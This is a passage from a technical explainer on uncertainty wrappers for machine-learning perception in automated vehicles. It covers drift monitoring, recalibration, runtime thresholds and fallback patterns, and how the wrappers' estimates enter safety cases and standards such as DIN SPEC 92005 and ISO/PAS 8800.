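Sensor errors are especially harmful when they coincide with the classifier's mistakes. If a neural network detects rain from the same camera image that the classifier uses, glare can make both fail. The wet pictures that end up in the dry leaf are then the hardest to classify, and the error rate there rises above 1.9%. A separate rain sensor makes this less likely, and comparing its readings with wiper use or a weather service can reveal that it is stuck.

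For ordinary measurement noise, Kläs describes forward uncertainty propagation, which replaces a measured value with a range of plausible values and their probabilities. In the tree whose estimate jumps from 16% to 43% at a distance of about 11.45 metres, a reading close to the boundary might have a 55% probability of belonging to the 16% leaf. The weighted average is then 28%. Kläs warns that the method can take too much computation for large models, but a small decision tree can process thousands of simulated distances quickly. The accuracy of the average depends on how well the engineers know the sensor's errors. A more cautious wrapper would report 43% whenever the true distance might lie beyond the boundary.

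### Manipulated inputs

An attacker can alter an input so that the classifier gets it wrong but a person notices nothing unusual. Suppose someone alters a stop sign in this way, and the weather is dry, the lens is clean, the sign is 20 metres away and the car is in Germany. These factors put the input in the leaf with the lowest uncertainty, so the wrapper reports an uncertainty of 0.6% for an answer that is almost certainly wrong.

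More calibration data cannot make the uncertainty estimates reliable under deliberate attack. A binomial bound assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, but an attacker chooses when and where to act and looks for cases in which the classifier fails. Even if the calibration data included some manipulated signs, their frequency would not predict the frequency of future attacks. Engineers can declare manipulated inputs out of scope, but the scope model then has to recognise them, and GPS coordinates and dates don't show whether a sign has been manipulated.

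Dario and colleagues class such attacks as errors on familiar-looking data and assign them to monitors that examine the model's hidden layers or outputs. A wrapper that treats the model as a black box has no access to the hidden layers. Comparing successive frames helps little if the sign itself has been manipulated, because the manipulation appears in every frame. An independent source, such as a map of stop sign positions, is more promising because the attacker would have to manipulate that as well. An attacker could also target the wrapper's own sensors, for example with false GPS signals. The wrapper's bounds therefore cover accidental errors but not deliberately caused ones, which require separate security measures.

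### Monitoring, recalibration and reweighting

The easiest remedy is to count how often inputs reach each leaf, which requires no labels. If the leaf for dense fog received 3% of the calibration pictures and now receives 9%, the engineers know that conditions have changed. They can multiply each leaf's bound by its new frequency and add the results to forecast the overall error rate. Comparing October with the previous October avoids alarms about normal seasonal changes. Fraunhofer IESE recommends setting baselines and thresholds for this monitoring, and planning how to react, at design time. But leaf counts cannot reveal the move to the district with parked vans, because pictures of pedestrians there still reach the same leaf.

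To notice that change, someone has to check the detector's answers. A small sample is enough to detect a large change. Suppose engineers label 100 random cases from the leaf with the 2.6% bound and raise an alarm at eight or more errors. If the true rate were 2.6%, they would raise the alarm in about one sample in 200. At the new rate of 10%, they would raise it in four samples out of five. Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise from 0.6% to 0.9%, with the same reliability takes more than 8,000 labelled cases.

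The labels are also hard to get. To find overlooked pedestrians, engineers need another sensor or people to review randomly chosen footage. Footage from moments of hard braking is easier to collect but not representative. For traffic signs, a car could use its reading from five metres away to check its earlier readings of the same sign. This takes little extra effort, but it misses every error that persists up close, such as one caused by mud on the sign.

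Once engineers have enough labelled recent cases, they can recalibrate by keeping the tree and calculating new bounds from those cases. For the leaf with the vans, 500 recent cases with 50 errors give a bound of about 15% at 99.9% confidence, and 10,000 cases with 1,000 errors give about 11%. Adding the old calibration cases would make the sample larger but pull the bound back towards its value under the old conditions. Each recalibration also brings a new risk that the sample happens to contain unusually few errors, which makes the bound too low. With monthly recalibration at 99.9% confidence, the probability that this happens to a leaf at least once in a year can reach 1.2%. If engineers retrain the classifier because of concept drift, they have to recalibrate every leaf.

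Reweighting can work without new labels if engineers know what has changed and by how much. Suppose the 10,000 calibration cases in the leaf record which pedestrians were behind vans. The detector made 9 errors on the 9,000 visible pedestrians and 200 on the 1,000 hidden ones. The engineers calculate a bound for each group at 99.95% confidence, which gives roughly 0.3% and 24%. They weight the two bounds equally because half of the pedestrians in the new district are behind vans. This gives a combined bound of about 12% at 99.9% confidence, compared with a true rate of 10%.

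This calculation assumes that the detector still fails at the old rate within each group and that the engineers know the new shares. If 60% of the pedestrians are behind vans instead of 50%, the true failure rate is 12% and almost no margin remains. If the car can tell at run time who is behind a van, splitting the leaf is better, because each pedestrian then gets the bound for their group. Reweighting is useful when the engineers know only the overall share, for instance from a survey of the streets. It cannot help with a sign that did not exist when they collected the data, because the data contain no examples of it to reweight.

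## How do the estimates enter decisions while a system is running?

A car that receives an uncertainty estimate with each output needs a rule for using the estimate. The simplest rule is to compare it with a fixed threshold. The car relies on the output if the estimate is at or below the threshold, and otherwise falls back on something safer, such as driving more slowly.

### A threshold from a risk budget

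Engineers can derive the threshold from the harm they are prepared to accept. Suppose a wrong output that nothing else catches causes harm with probability 0.05, and a harm probability of 0.0005 per decision is tolerable. Relying on an output with uncertainty *u* causes harm with probability at most 0.05 × *u*, which stays within the budget if

*u* ≤ 0.0005 / 0.05 = 0.01.

A strict threshold lowers availability, the share of the time that the normal function stays on. For example, suppose that in the invented traffic-sign tree from earlier, 50% of the pictures show nearby signs in dry weather, 10% nearby signs in rain, 35% distant signs through a clean lens and 5% distant signs through a dirty one. The probability of being in scope is 99.9%.

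| Tolerable harm per decision | Highest acceptable uncertainty | Outputs the car relies on | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1% | nearby signs in dry weather | 50% |
| 0.002 | 4% | all nearby signs | 60% |
| 0.003 | 6% | all except distant signs through a dirty lens | 95% |

Availability rises in steps because all the pictures in a leaf share one estimate. It can also drop to zero. If the scope probability were 99% instead of 99.9%, even the best leaf would have a combined uncertainty of 1.6%, so a car with a 1% threshold would never use the classifier.

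In the traffic-sign study by Groß and colleagues, the time-series wrapper gave 65.9% of measured cases an uncertainty of 0.72%. A 1% threshold would therefore keep the function on in at least 65.9% of cases, provided the scope probability was at least 99.72%. The ordinary wrapper never gave an estimate below 1%, so the function would never be available with the same threshold.

The budget can apply to every decision or only to the average, and this affects which outputs the system can use. With an average budget of 0.0005, the car in the example could also use nearby signs in rain, because the decisions it declines add no risk from wrong outputs. But each decision in the rain would carry a risk of up to 0.00175, three and a half times the budget. An average budget therefore brings back the problem with a single average error rate that wrappers were meant to solve.

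The fallback also has risks, which the calculation above does not include. For example, a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway because its classifier is uncertain may be hit from behind.

A budget of 0.0005 per decision is also far too high for a real car. At one decision per minute, it allows one harmful event every 33 hours. For the most critical car functions, Vasudevan, Abdullatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework to Handle Uncertainties of Machine Learning Models*, give a limit of 10<sup>−8</sup> catastrophic events per driving hour. With 60 decisions an hour and the same harm probability of 0.05, the uncertainty could not exceed about 3 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. To reach that at 99.9% confidence, a leaf would need roughly two billion calibration cases without an error. Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, start from the same gap between the safety targets for critical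 manoeuvres and the much lower reliability of perception. A threshold on the uncertainty therefore has to be combined with other safeguards that make a wrong output much less likely to lead to harm.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the *simplex* pattern, a simple, trusted controller takes over when a monitor finds a problem with the complex one. For example, a neural network might normally steer a car, while a conventional controller can only keep it in its lane and bring it to a stop. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) call the pattern runtime assurance in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, and see compelling evidence that it works well in aviation. The monitor, the switch and the simple controller have to meet stricter development requirements than the complex controller, which engineers may then develop to a lower standard.

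An uncertainty wrapper could serve as the monitor, or as part of it. Fenn and colleagues describe a variant in which the monitor has its own sensors for conditions known to degrade the network's performance, much as a wrapper uses a rain sensor. However, current aviation practice requires the monitor to detect every failure condition of the complex function in all operating conditions, and a wrapper only limits the rate of undetected failures. If the car relies on every output with an uncertainty of 0.6%, up to six in a thousand of those outputs may be wrong, and the wrapper doesn't identify which ones. Fenn and colleagues doubt that any monitor can meet the aviation requirement for a machine-learning function.

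The monitor must also be simpler to verify than the function it monitors. A decision tree with a rain sensor and a GPS receiver may qualify. If the wrapper uses a second neural network to detect rain or dirt in the image, engineers have to assure that network to the monitor's higher standard, and they wanted to avoid the difficulty of assuring a neural network to that standard.

Switching can be dangerous in itself. If the uncertainty estimate flips at a boundary in the tree, as in the pedestrian example, the car could switch back and forth between two controllers. Engineers can prevent this by letting the car fall back immediately but return to the normal function only after the estimate has stayed low for a few seconds, although this makes the normal function available less of the time.

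### Four ways to pass on an uncertain value

If the system can replace a single doubtful value, the whole controller doesn't have to change. Groß and colleagues developed four patterns for this, using their car-following example, in which the dangerous error is to underestimate the road friction for the vehicle in front. Each pattern puts an *uncertainty handler* between the component that estimates the friction and the one that calculates the safe gap. The handler passes on one friction value, so the rest of the system doesn't have to work with probabilities.

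An *uncertainty supervisor* receives the estimated value and one uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a fixed threshold, the supervisor replaces the value with the worst case, here the highest friction the vehicle in front could encounter.

A *safety margin selector* instead receives a curve that gives the uncertainty for every possible friction value. It picks the least pessimistic value whose uncertainty is still acceptable.

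Each pattern also has an *adaptive* version, in which the threshold depends on the situation. For example, if a wrong value causes harm with probability 0.05 at normal speed but only 0.005 at walking pace, the same risk budget allows an uncertainty of 1% at normal speed and 10% at walking pace.

Suppose the model estimates a friction of 0.80 on a dry road, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.03. On snow it estimates 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The acceptable uncertainty is 10<sup>−5</sup> and the worst-case friction is 1.1. The margin selector passes on 0.93 for the dry road and 0.67 for snow. A supervisor adds a margin that engineers fix in advance, say 0.15. On the dry road it passes on 0.95, which is almost as good. But on snow, the true friction exceeds 0.56 with a probability of 0.6%, far above the acceptable uncertainty, so the supervisor passes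 on the worst case, 1.1.

The patterns therefore suit different outputs. A margin selector needs a quantity on a scale, such as friction, distance or speed, where errors in one direction are harmless. A type of traffic sign has no such scale, so a supervisor is the natural choice, and it needs only the single bound from an ordinary wrapper. The adaptive versions are useful only if the harm varies a lot between situations and the system can reliably identify the current one.

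### How a safety constraint limits behaviour

The friction value affects the car's behaviour through a safety constraint, which requires the current gap to be at least as large as the safe gap. For two vehicles travelling at the same speed *v*, the safe gap is

*d*<sub>safe</sub> = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*<sub>F</sub>) − *v*² / (2*b*<sub>L</sub>),

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the stopping distance of the following car, which may still accelerate at rate *a* during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at rate *b*<sub>F</sub>. The last term is the braking distance of the vehicle in front. Its braking rate *b*<sub>L</sub> is 9.81 m/s² times the friction, unless its brakes are too weak to use all the grip.

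At 72 km/h, the following car needs 36.0 metres to stop, given a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a braking rate of 6 m/s². If the true friction for the vehicle in front is 0.80, the safe gap is 10.5 metres. The worst case of 1.1 gives 17.5 metres, and the margin selector's value of 0.93 gives 14.1 metres. An estimate of 0.60 would give only 2.0 metres.

Suppose the actual gap is 15 metres. With the margin selector's value, both vehicles can continue at 72 km/h. If the road and vehicles stay the same but the uncertainty rises and the system has to assume a friction of 1.1, the following car must drop back to 17.5 metres, or both vehicles must slow to about 66 km/h.

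In *Handling Uncertainties of Data-Driven Models in Compliance with Safety Constraints* (2021), Kläs, Adler and colleagues worked out one way to handle uncertainty in such a constraint. They also argued that, safety aside, a learned model is a reasonable way to estimate the friction. Groß and colleagues later added the alternatives and compared them in a simulation.

The simulated vehicles drove in an established platoon at 60 to 80 km/h. The weather frequencies were 300 days a year for dry weather, 100 for light rain, 60 for snow and 5 for heavy or freezing rain. These add up to 465 days, so they work only as relative weights. The acceptable uncertainty was 10<sup>−6</sup>. In the adaptive versions, it rose to 10<sup>−5</sup> while a driver was supervising, which was half of the time.

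| Handling of the friction value | Average safe gap, reaction in 0.1 s | Average safe gap, reaction in 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| One uncertainty for all situations | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

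The best pattern shortened the gap by 29% with the fast reaction and by 13% with the slow one. The saving was 4.3 metres in both cases, because the friction of the vehicle in front does not affect the distance the following car covers while it reacts. Most of the improvement over the simple supervisor came from passing on the whole curve, which saved 2.0 metres, while adapting the threshold saved about 0.3 metres.

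The gain depends on an accurate model. With an estimated friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, none of the patterns did better than the worst case, because an uncertainty of 10<sup>−5</sup> requires a margin of more than four standard deviations. Adding that margin of 0.43 to 0.9 gives a value above 1.1. For very accurate models, the exact threshold hardly mattered.

These results are probably optimistic, because no wrapper supplied the uncertainties. Groß and colleagues assumed normally distributed errors with known standard deviations, so they could calculate the probability of a one-in-a-million error directly. A real wrapper would have to establish that probability from calibration data. At 99.9% confidence, a leaf needs about 690,000 independent cases without a dangerous error for a bound of 10<sup>−5</sup>, and 6.9 million for 10<sup>−6</sup>. To supply the whole curve, the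 wrapper would also need a separate bound on how often the true friction exceeds the estimate by each margin, such as 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15.

### Objections to the patterns

Fenn and colleagues examine the four patterns from an aviation perspective. They point out that engineers need an independently established worst-case value, which exists for friction but not for every perception task. The uncertainty estimates must also be trustworthy, and they are not if a model is confidently wrong on a manipulated or unfamiliar input.

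One objection to adapting the threshold to the situation is that it is circular. To choose the threshold, the car must recognise its situation, which generally requires perception, and uncertain perception was the original problem. The objection is strong if the threshold depends on whether pedestrians are nearby, but much weaker if it depends on speed, which a car can measure without machine learning.

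Their most basic objection is that the patterns use up part of the safety margin to gain performance, when aviation rules require that margin for conditions nobody foresaw. Engineers would have to show that the system is safe at every smaller margin it might choose. Small reductions can also accumulate across aircraft, airports and traffic control until the whole is riskier than anyone approved. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the patterns in their current form are unlikely to be acceptable for critical aviation functions. For cars, the argument at least means that the 4.3 metres saved in the simulation would also have protected against errors that the model of the situation left out.

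Groß and colleagues also warn that if engineers divide driving into very many narrow situations, each will look rare and seem to justify a lax threshold, even though together they may make up most of a journey. The car safety standard ISO 26262 includes a warning against lowering requirements in this way.

Choosing a threshold is harder when several values are uncertain. Engineers can divide the acceptable uncertainty between them, for example 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> each for two values. This is safe even if the errors are related, but wasteful when one value doesn't need its share and the other just exceeds it. Alternatively, they can combine all the uncertainties first and put a single handler on the safe gap. This requires knowing how the errors depend on each other. Groß and colleagues leave that as an open problem, along with dependence between successive moments.

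### Dynamic risk management

The patterns adjust one value, while *dynamic risk management* extends the idea to the whole system, which plans using the risk of its current situation instead of fixed worst-case assumptions. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) presents it as Fraunhofer IESE's framework for highly automated systems. While running, the system repeatedly observes its situation, assesses the risk and its own capabilities, plans how to stay safe without losing more performance than necessary, and carries out the plan.

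Risk assessment covers what could go wrong outside the system, such as a cyclist swerving, while capability assessment covers what the system can currently guarantee. *Safety-critical systems with Machine Learning component* (Schneider, 2022) illustrates how capability assessment might work for emergency braking. If the friction is above 0.9 and the brakes are strong enough, the car guarantees a stopping distance below 10 metres. If the friction is between 0.7 and 0.9, it guarantees 20 metres. Below 0.7, or in heavy rain, it gives no guarantee. Safety engineers check all the variants during development, so at run time the car only has to determine which conditions hold.

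A wrapper's estimate can enter the system's assessment of its own sensing or its assessment of how dangerous the situation is. If a platooning car's interpretation of its camera images is uncertain, the car can rate its sensing as poor and request a larger gap, or it can rate the situation as more dangerous. If it does both, it counts the same uncertainty twice and keeps too much distance. Schneider, Reich and colleagues warn that engineers must separate the two assessments carefully.

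Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use a single Bayesian network, a graph that links causes and effects by conditional probabilities. The network combines critical operating conditions, derived from a hazard analysis, with the uncertainties from the data and the model. At run time, the system enters the conditions it observes into the network and gets an expected performance and a variance. Their case study is the object detector of an automated parking system.

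This use requires more of the estimates than a simple threshold does. They must refer to the failure mode that matters for the risk in question. They must also cover the next few seconds, because risk assessment is predictive, whereas a wrapper's bound applies to the current output. And they must be low enough to be useful. Schneider, Reich and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty is often so high that the system would take countermeasures too frequently, and they suggest combining successive images to lower it. They expect simpler, conventional safeguards to remain responsible for safety, with dynamic risk management as an additional layer, and say that work on the complete framework is just beginning.

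### Decisions left to people

A system can hand the decision to a person instead of choosing a fallback itself. Vasudevan and colleagues propose a monitor that switches between the automated system, the driver and a fail-safe mode according to the current uncertainty. Their framework includes a transition time in which the driver can safely take control. They take the uncertainty estimate from the neural network itself rather than from a wrapper. They illustrate the proposal with a lane-keeping system but report no experiment.

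The main difficulty with handing control to the driver is the time it takes. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 25-metre scope of Gerber and colleagues' pedestrian detector in 1.8 seconds. If a distracted driver needs ten seconds to take over, the car travels 139 metres before then. A high uncertainty for the pedestrian ahead therefore comes much too late for a handover, and the car has to brake by itself. A wrapper is more useful for handovers when the cause of the uncertainty is predictable. If the weather service reports dense fog two kilometres ahead, the car can look up the leaf for fog and alert the driver more than two minutes in advance.

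A laboratory or a factory has more time. Jöckel and colleagues intended their estimates for blood cells to help users decide whether and how to use a result. In a factory, a camera might inspect 10,000 parts a day and send the uncertain cases to staff who can check 500 of them. The staff's capacity then determines the threshold, instead of a risk budget. A decision tree gives every part in a leaf the same estimate, so if the most uncertain leaf contains 800 parts, the staff can't use the estimates to choose which 500 to check. Smoother estimates, or a second criterion such as the value of the part, would help.

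*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) lists stable thresholds or reliable abstention as requirements for automatic control, and a faithful, understandable presentation as the requirement for communication with people. Wrappers are weak at communication because they produce two percentages that are easy to confuse. One of Schneider's slides shows the output "no stop sign" with possible uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.40 and a confidence of 0.9999. A user could easily mistake the confidence for the probability that there is no stop sign, although it describes how dependable the uncertainty bound is. "Wrong in at most 40 of 100 cases like this one" would be clearer, especially with the reason from the tree, such as a dirty lens. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people make better decisions when they see a wrapper's estimate.

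### Use in industry

The best-documented industrial application is a project with IAV, a German automotive engineering company. According to Fraunhofer IESE's project page, *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates*, the institute and IAV applied the wrapper to an existing AI component, and IAV's staff learned the method in workshops and hands-on training. The institute expects that engineers can find the types of situation with high uncertainty during development and change the design to deal with them. It also expects that the system can keep its normal function on more often at run time because it doesn't always have to assume the worst case. The page gives no figures for either benefit and doesn't name the component, so it shows that a company could adopt the method, but not that a product became safer or more available.

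Fraunhofer IESE also offers to add uncertainty estimates to companies' existing AI applications. Its examples are traffic signs, pedestrians and blood cells, the same three as in the published studies. No publicly described product appears to use a wrapper's estimate to control its behaviour.

The evidence for these ideas varies. The simplex pattern has a track record in aviation, but with other kinds of monitor. The gains from the four patterns come from a simulation with assumed uncertainties, and dynamic risk management is still a plan with only some parts finished. Related work on other systems also relies heavily on simulation. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used more than 5,000 simulated flights to link uncertain control behaviour in drones to unsafe flight.

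A carmaker could collect better evidence without endangering anyone by running a wrapper in shadow mode, where it records what it would have decided while a person drives. At one decision per minute, 100 hours of varied driving would give 6,000 decisions, enough to measure availability to within one or two percentage points. Checking the risk takes more work, because someone has to label the outputs that the car would have relied on. If 0.6% of those outputs were wrong, about 6,000 independent labelled cases would show with 99.9% confidence that the true error rate was below 1%.

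## What can the estimates show in a safety case, and what do standards ask for?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers typically prepare one before a major decision, such as whether to release a system, and an independent third party reviews it. Safety cases are common in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicle development.

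The argument in a safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that a car stops reliably at stop signs. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence, such as a test report. An uncertainty wrapper can provide evidence for the smaller claim that the data-driven component rarely gives a wrong output without a warning. Other evidence has to show that the brakes work and that the car reacts properly to warnings.

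### Two criteria for acceptable risk

Kläs and colleagues use two criteria to argue that such a component is safe. Its failure probability must not exceed a fixed target, and the remaining risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means that developers keep adding safety measures until further ones would cost too much for what they achieve.

Neither ALARP nor a target is enough by itself. Suppose the best available classifier overlooks one stop sign in 200. Its developers may have done everything reasonable, but a car that relied on it alone would regularly fail to yield to other drivers. A target can also be so lax that a mediocre classifier meets it, in which case ALARP still requires the developers to improve it.

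The target can come from different principles. *Minimum endogenous mortality* allows a new technical system to add only very little to the risk of death that people already face. A *positive risk balance* requires automated cars to cause fewer crashes than human drivers.

Failure probabilities are unusual for software. Safety standards set them for whole safety functions and apply them to hardware that breaks at random, whereas software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. Kläs and colleagues argue that a probability still makes sense for a learned model, because some faults will almost certainly remain and tests can estimate how often they will cause failures in operation. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other companies, puts probabilistic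 assessment first among seven main challenges.

A wrapper's bounds mainly support the claim about the target. They can also help with ALARP, because a leaf with a high bound shows developers where improvement is most needed.

### From a target for the car to a target for the component

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) shows how engineers might derive a component's target failure rate. The example follows ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. A safety analysis of the whole vehicle determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. If it may miss 0.1 signs and typically passes 50 over that distance, the permitted failure rate is 0.2% per sign.

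The component processes single frames, however, so Hawkins requires it to detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of the frames that contain one. The rate per frame does not determine the rate per sign. If the missed 5% are all the frames of one sign in 20, the component misses 25 times as many signs as permitted.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the vehicle's risk limit into acceptable error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in certain conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. A wrapper does not determine the acceptable rates, so a bound of 0.6% per frame becomes evidence of safety only when engineers have worked out which rate per frame is acceptable.

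### A stop-sign argument, premise by premise

In the example by Kläs and colleagues, the component may overlook at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning, and the engineers want to show this with 99.99% confidence. Let *f* be the probability that the classifier overlooks a sign within its target application scope, and *s* the probability that the car is within that scope. The component gives a warning for a share *d* of the overlooked signs and detects a share *g* of the cases outside the scope. If every output outside the scope counts as a failure, then

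P(failure without a warning) ≤ *s* × *f* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *g*).

The published formula omits one factor of *s*, which makes no visible difference here. The more the other terms contribute, the less is left for *f*. Each row of the table adds one premise to those above it.

| Premise | Highest permitted *f* | The same with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| The test data are representative | 0.20% | 0.10% |
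| The car is in scope 99.95% of the time | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| The component warns of 30% of the failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A GPS check detects use abroad | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The scope premise uses up a quarter of the target before any testing starts. The 30% is the approximate lower bound, at 99.99% confidence, from a test in which the component flagged 85 of about 200 overlooked signs (42.5%). For the GPS check, Kläs and colleagues assume that half of the out-of-scope use is driving abroad and that GPS detects 99% of it, so *g* is 0.495. Wrong labels tighten the test requirement most. In the second row, they reduce the number of signs that the classifier may overlook in a test of 100,000 from about 106 to about 25.

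A wrapper belongs in the third row because a component can flag every output whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Kläs and colleagues measure *d* on signs that the classifier overlooked, so they don't have to assume that the wrapper and the classifier fail independently.

With the example's figures, the argument narrowly fails. If the classifier overlooks 200 signs in 100,000, the upper bound on *f* is about 0.26%, above the permitted 0.25%. The engineers can meet the target by directly counting the 115 signs that were overlooked without a warning. The upper bound on the rate of such signs is about 0.16%, and the scope term raises it to about 0.19%. This count also needs only one statistical bound, which avoids the loss of confidence from combining two. The longer formula is still useful for finding which improvement would help most.

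Developers can also meet such a target simply by making the component warn more often. A component that flags every output never fails without a warning, but is useless. The safety case therefore has to cover how often warnings occur and what the car does after each one.

The 0.2% is an average over all stop signs. A wrapper can support the stronger claim that the failure rate is below the limit in every leaf the car relies on, but this requires enough cases in each leaf.

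### Premises that rest on judgement

The 99.99% confidence level does not cover the experts' estimate of the scope probability. If the car is out of scope 0.2% of the time instead of 0.05%, and there is no GPS check, the scope term uses up the entire target, so no test result could be good enough to meet it.

Engineers also decide where the scope ends. A narrow scope is easier to test, but the car leaves it more often. Kläs and colleagues recommend advanced out-of-scope detectors as a final safeguard. However, they consider it questionable to rely on these detectors in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs to measure their performance on. The GPS check is an exception, since engineers can estimate from existing data how often cars drive abroad.

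Engineers also have to judge whether the data are representative. In Hawkins's example, they develop a component for British roads with about 52,000 images from German roads, taken with a different camera. They remove signs that don't exist in Britain and check that the cameras are comparable. No test on German images can show whether the streets are similar enough. The final test set also contains extra images of extreme conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. These help to find weaknesses, but engineers would have to reweight the results before using them for a bound.

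A leaf's bound is valid for the leaf as a whole even if the engineers have missed an important quality factor. But the claim that no situation is too dangerous depends on having factors that identify the dangerous ones. Hawkins lists rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is, with three or four levels each. Showing an error rate below 0.1% at 99.9% confidence for each of the 1,728 combinations would take about 12 million cases, even if the model made no errors. A decision tree needs far fewer because it merges combinations with similar error rates, but a reviewer can always ask about a factor that isn't on the list.

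Better documentation makes these judgements easier to review. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) presents a framework for producing safety-case evidence in Python and Jupyter Notebook, which data scientists already use, and demonstrates it on test data quality. A reviewer can then rerun the analysis behind a claim, but still has to decide whether the data resemble real traffic closely enough.

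### How many cases a rare failure takes

Engineers can rearrange the bound for a leaf without errors to find how many independent cases they need to rule out a failure rate *p*. At 99.9% confidence, the number is

*n* = ln(0.001) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 6.9 / *p*.

The 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. It would be 3.0 at 95% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure |
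|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,900 | 9,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69,000 | 92,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 690,000 | 920,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.9 million | 9.2 million |

Suppose a test car passes one stop sign every 5 kilometres at an average speed of 50 km/h. The car would need 79 years of non-stop driving to record 6.9 million signs. A fleet of 100 cars would need nine and a half months, and someone would have to check the label of every sign. If a leaf for dense fog receives 1% of the signs, showing the same rate for that leaf takes 100 times as much driving.

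The component also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in ten million, a tenth of the target in the last row, it still has a 50% chance of failing at least once in 6.9 million cases. Engineers can plan a larger test that allows a few failures, but they have to fix its size in advance. If they keep testing until the result looks good, the stated confidence level no longer applies.

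When developers release a new version of the classifier, they can run it on the old recordings without driving again, as long as they have not used those recordings to improve it.

### What redundancy and fallback can add

Few projects can collect millions of independent cases for each leaf, so engineers try to reach very low failure rates by combining safeguards. Suppose a camera-based classifier and a second system each overlook at most one stop sign in 1,000. Showing that rate takes about 6,900 cases per system. If their failures are independent, both overlook the same sign at most once in a million signs.

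The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the failures are independent. Even a correlation of 0.001 between the failures would double the joint failure rate, and Gottschalk and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between their most different networks.

Testing the assumption takes as much data as the second system was supposed to save. To show that the second system fails on at most one in 1,000 of the signs that the first one overlooks, engineers need about 6,900 such signs. If the first system overlooks one sign in 1,000, they have to record about 6.9 million signs. The same applies to a wrapper meant to flag 99.9% of a classifier's failures.

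Engineers therefore usually have to use the way the systems work to argue that their failures are independent. A digital map of stop signs doesn't depend on light or rain as a camera does, but both may fail at roadworks. If 2% of stop signs are missing from the map and the classifier overlooks 0.2% of all signs, independent failures would coincide in 0.004% of cases. If the signs missing from the map are mostly temporary ones in odd positions, and the classifier overlooks 3% of these missing signs, both systems fail in 0.06% of cases, 15 times as many.

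A fallback has its own assumptions, so the safety case needs evidence that it works in the conditions that cause warnings. Heavy rain, for example, raises the classifier's uncertainty and lengthens the braking distance. A fallback tested mainly on dry roads might fail much more often when it is needed.

### DIN SPEC 92005

DIN SPEC 92005, the German document on uncertainty in machine learning, is dated March 2024, although Fraunhofer IESE says it was released in January 2024. A consortium wrote and approved the 46-page text, so it lacks the broad consensus behind a full DIN standard. It is free, and its use is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

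The document groups its requirements and recommendations under twelve headings. Four of them, on situation awareness, separation of concerns, statistical confidence and overconfidence, match a wrapper's main features. Others include calibration, agnosticism (a wrapper treats the model as a black box) and whether people can understand the results. The six headings from situation awareness to statistical confidence begin on the same page, so the text under each can be only a few sentences long. The document can serve as a checklist, but it has little room for detailed instructions on how to choose a confidence level or argue that calibration data are representative.

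An annex presents two non-binding worked examples. In one, a drone combines successive detections of a landing pad as it descends. The other uses an uncertainty wrapper for traffic-sign recognition. It shows which outside information the wrapper receives and gives a decision tree with semantic factors, meaning factors people can name, such as rain.

Michael Kläs's role as deputy chairman may partly explain why the headings closely match the features of a wrapper. But the document also covers methods specific to one type of model, so it does not present wrappers as the only option.

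### International standards

An international successor, ISO/IEC TS 25223, is in preparation. Its proposal, IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, follows the German document's order of definitions, applications, methods and requirements, with use cases in an annex. It extends the scope from machine learning to AI systems in general and to every stage of their life cycle.

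ISO/IEC registered the project on 6 August 2024. According to the official listing, it is still at that first stage (20.00), and a working group has prepared a draft. The draft has therefore not yet reached the committee stage, when national bodies comment on it. A joint ISO and IEC group on functional safety and AI is responsible for the project, so safety engineers will probably strongly influence the text.

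The German economics ministry is funding a 30-month project to support this work. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* page describes the project as a collaboration between industry, research and standardisation bodies to make uncertainty in AI measurable and standardise its treatment internationally.

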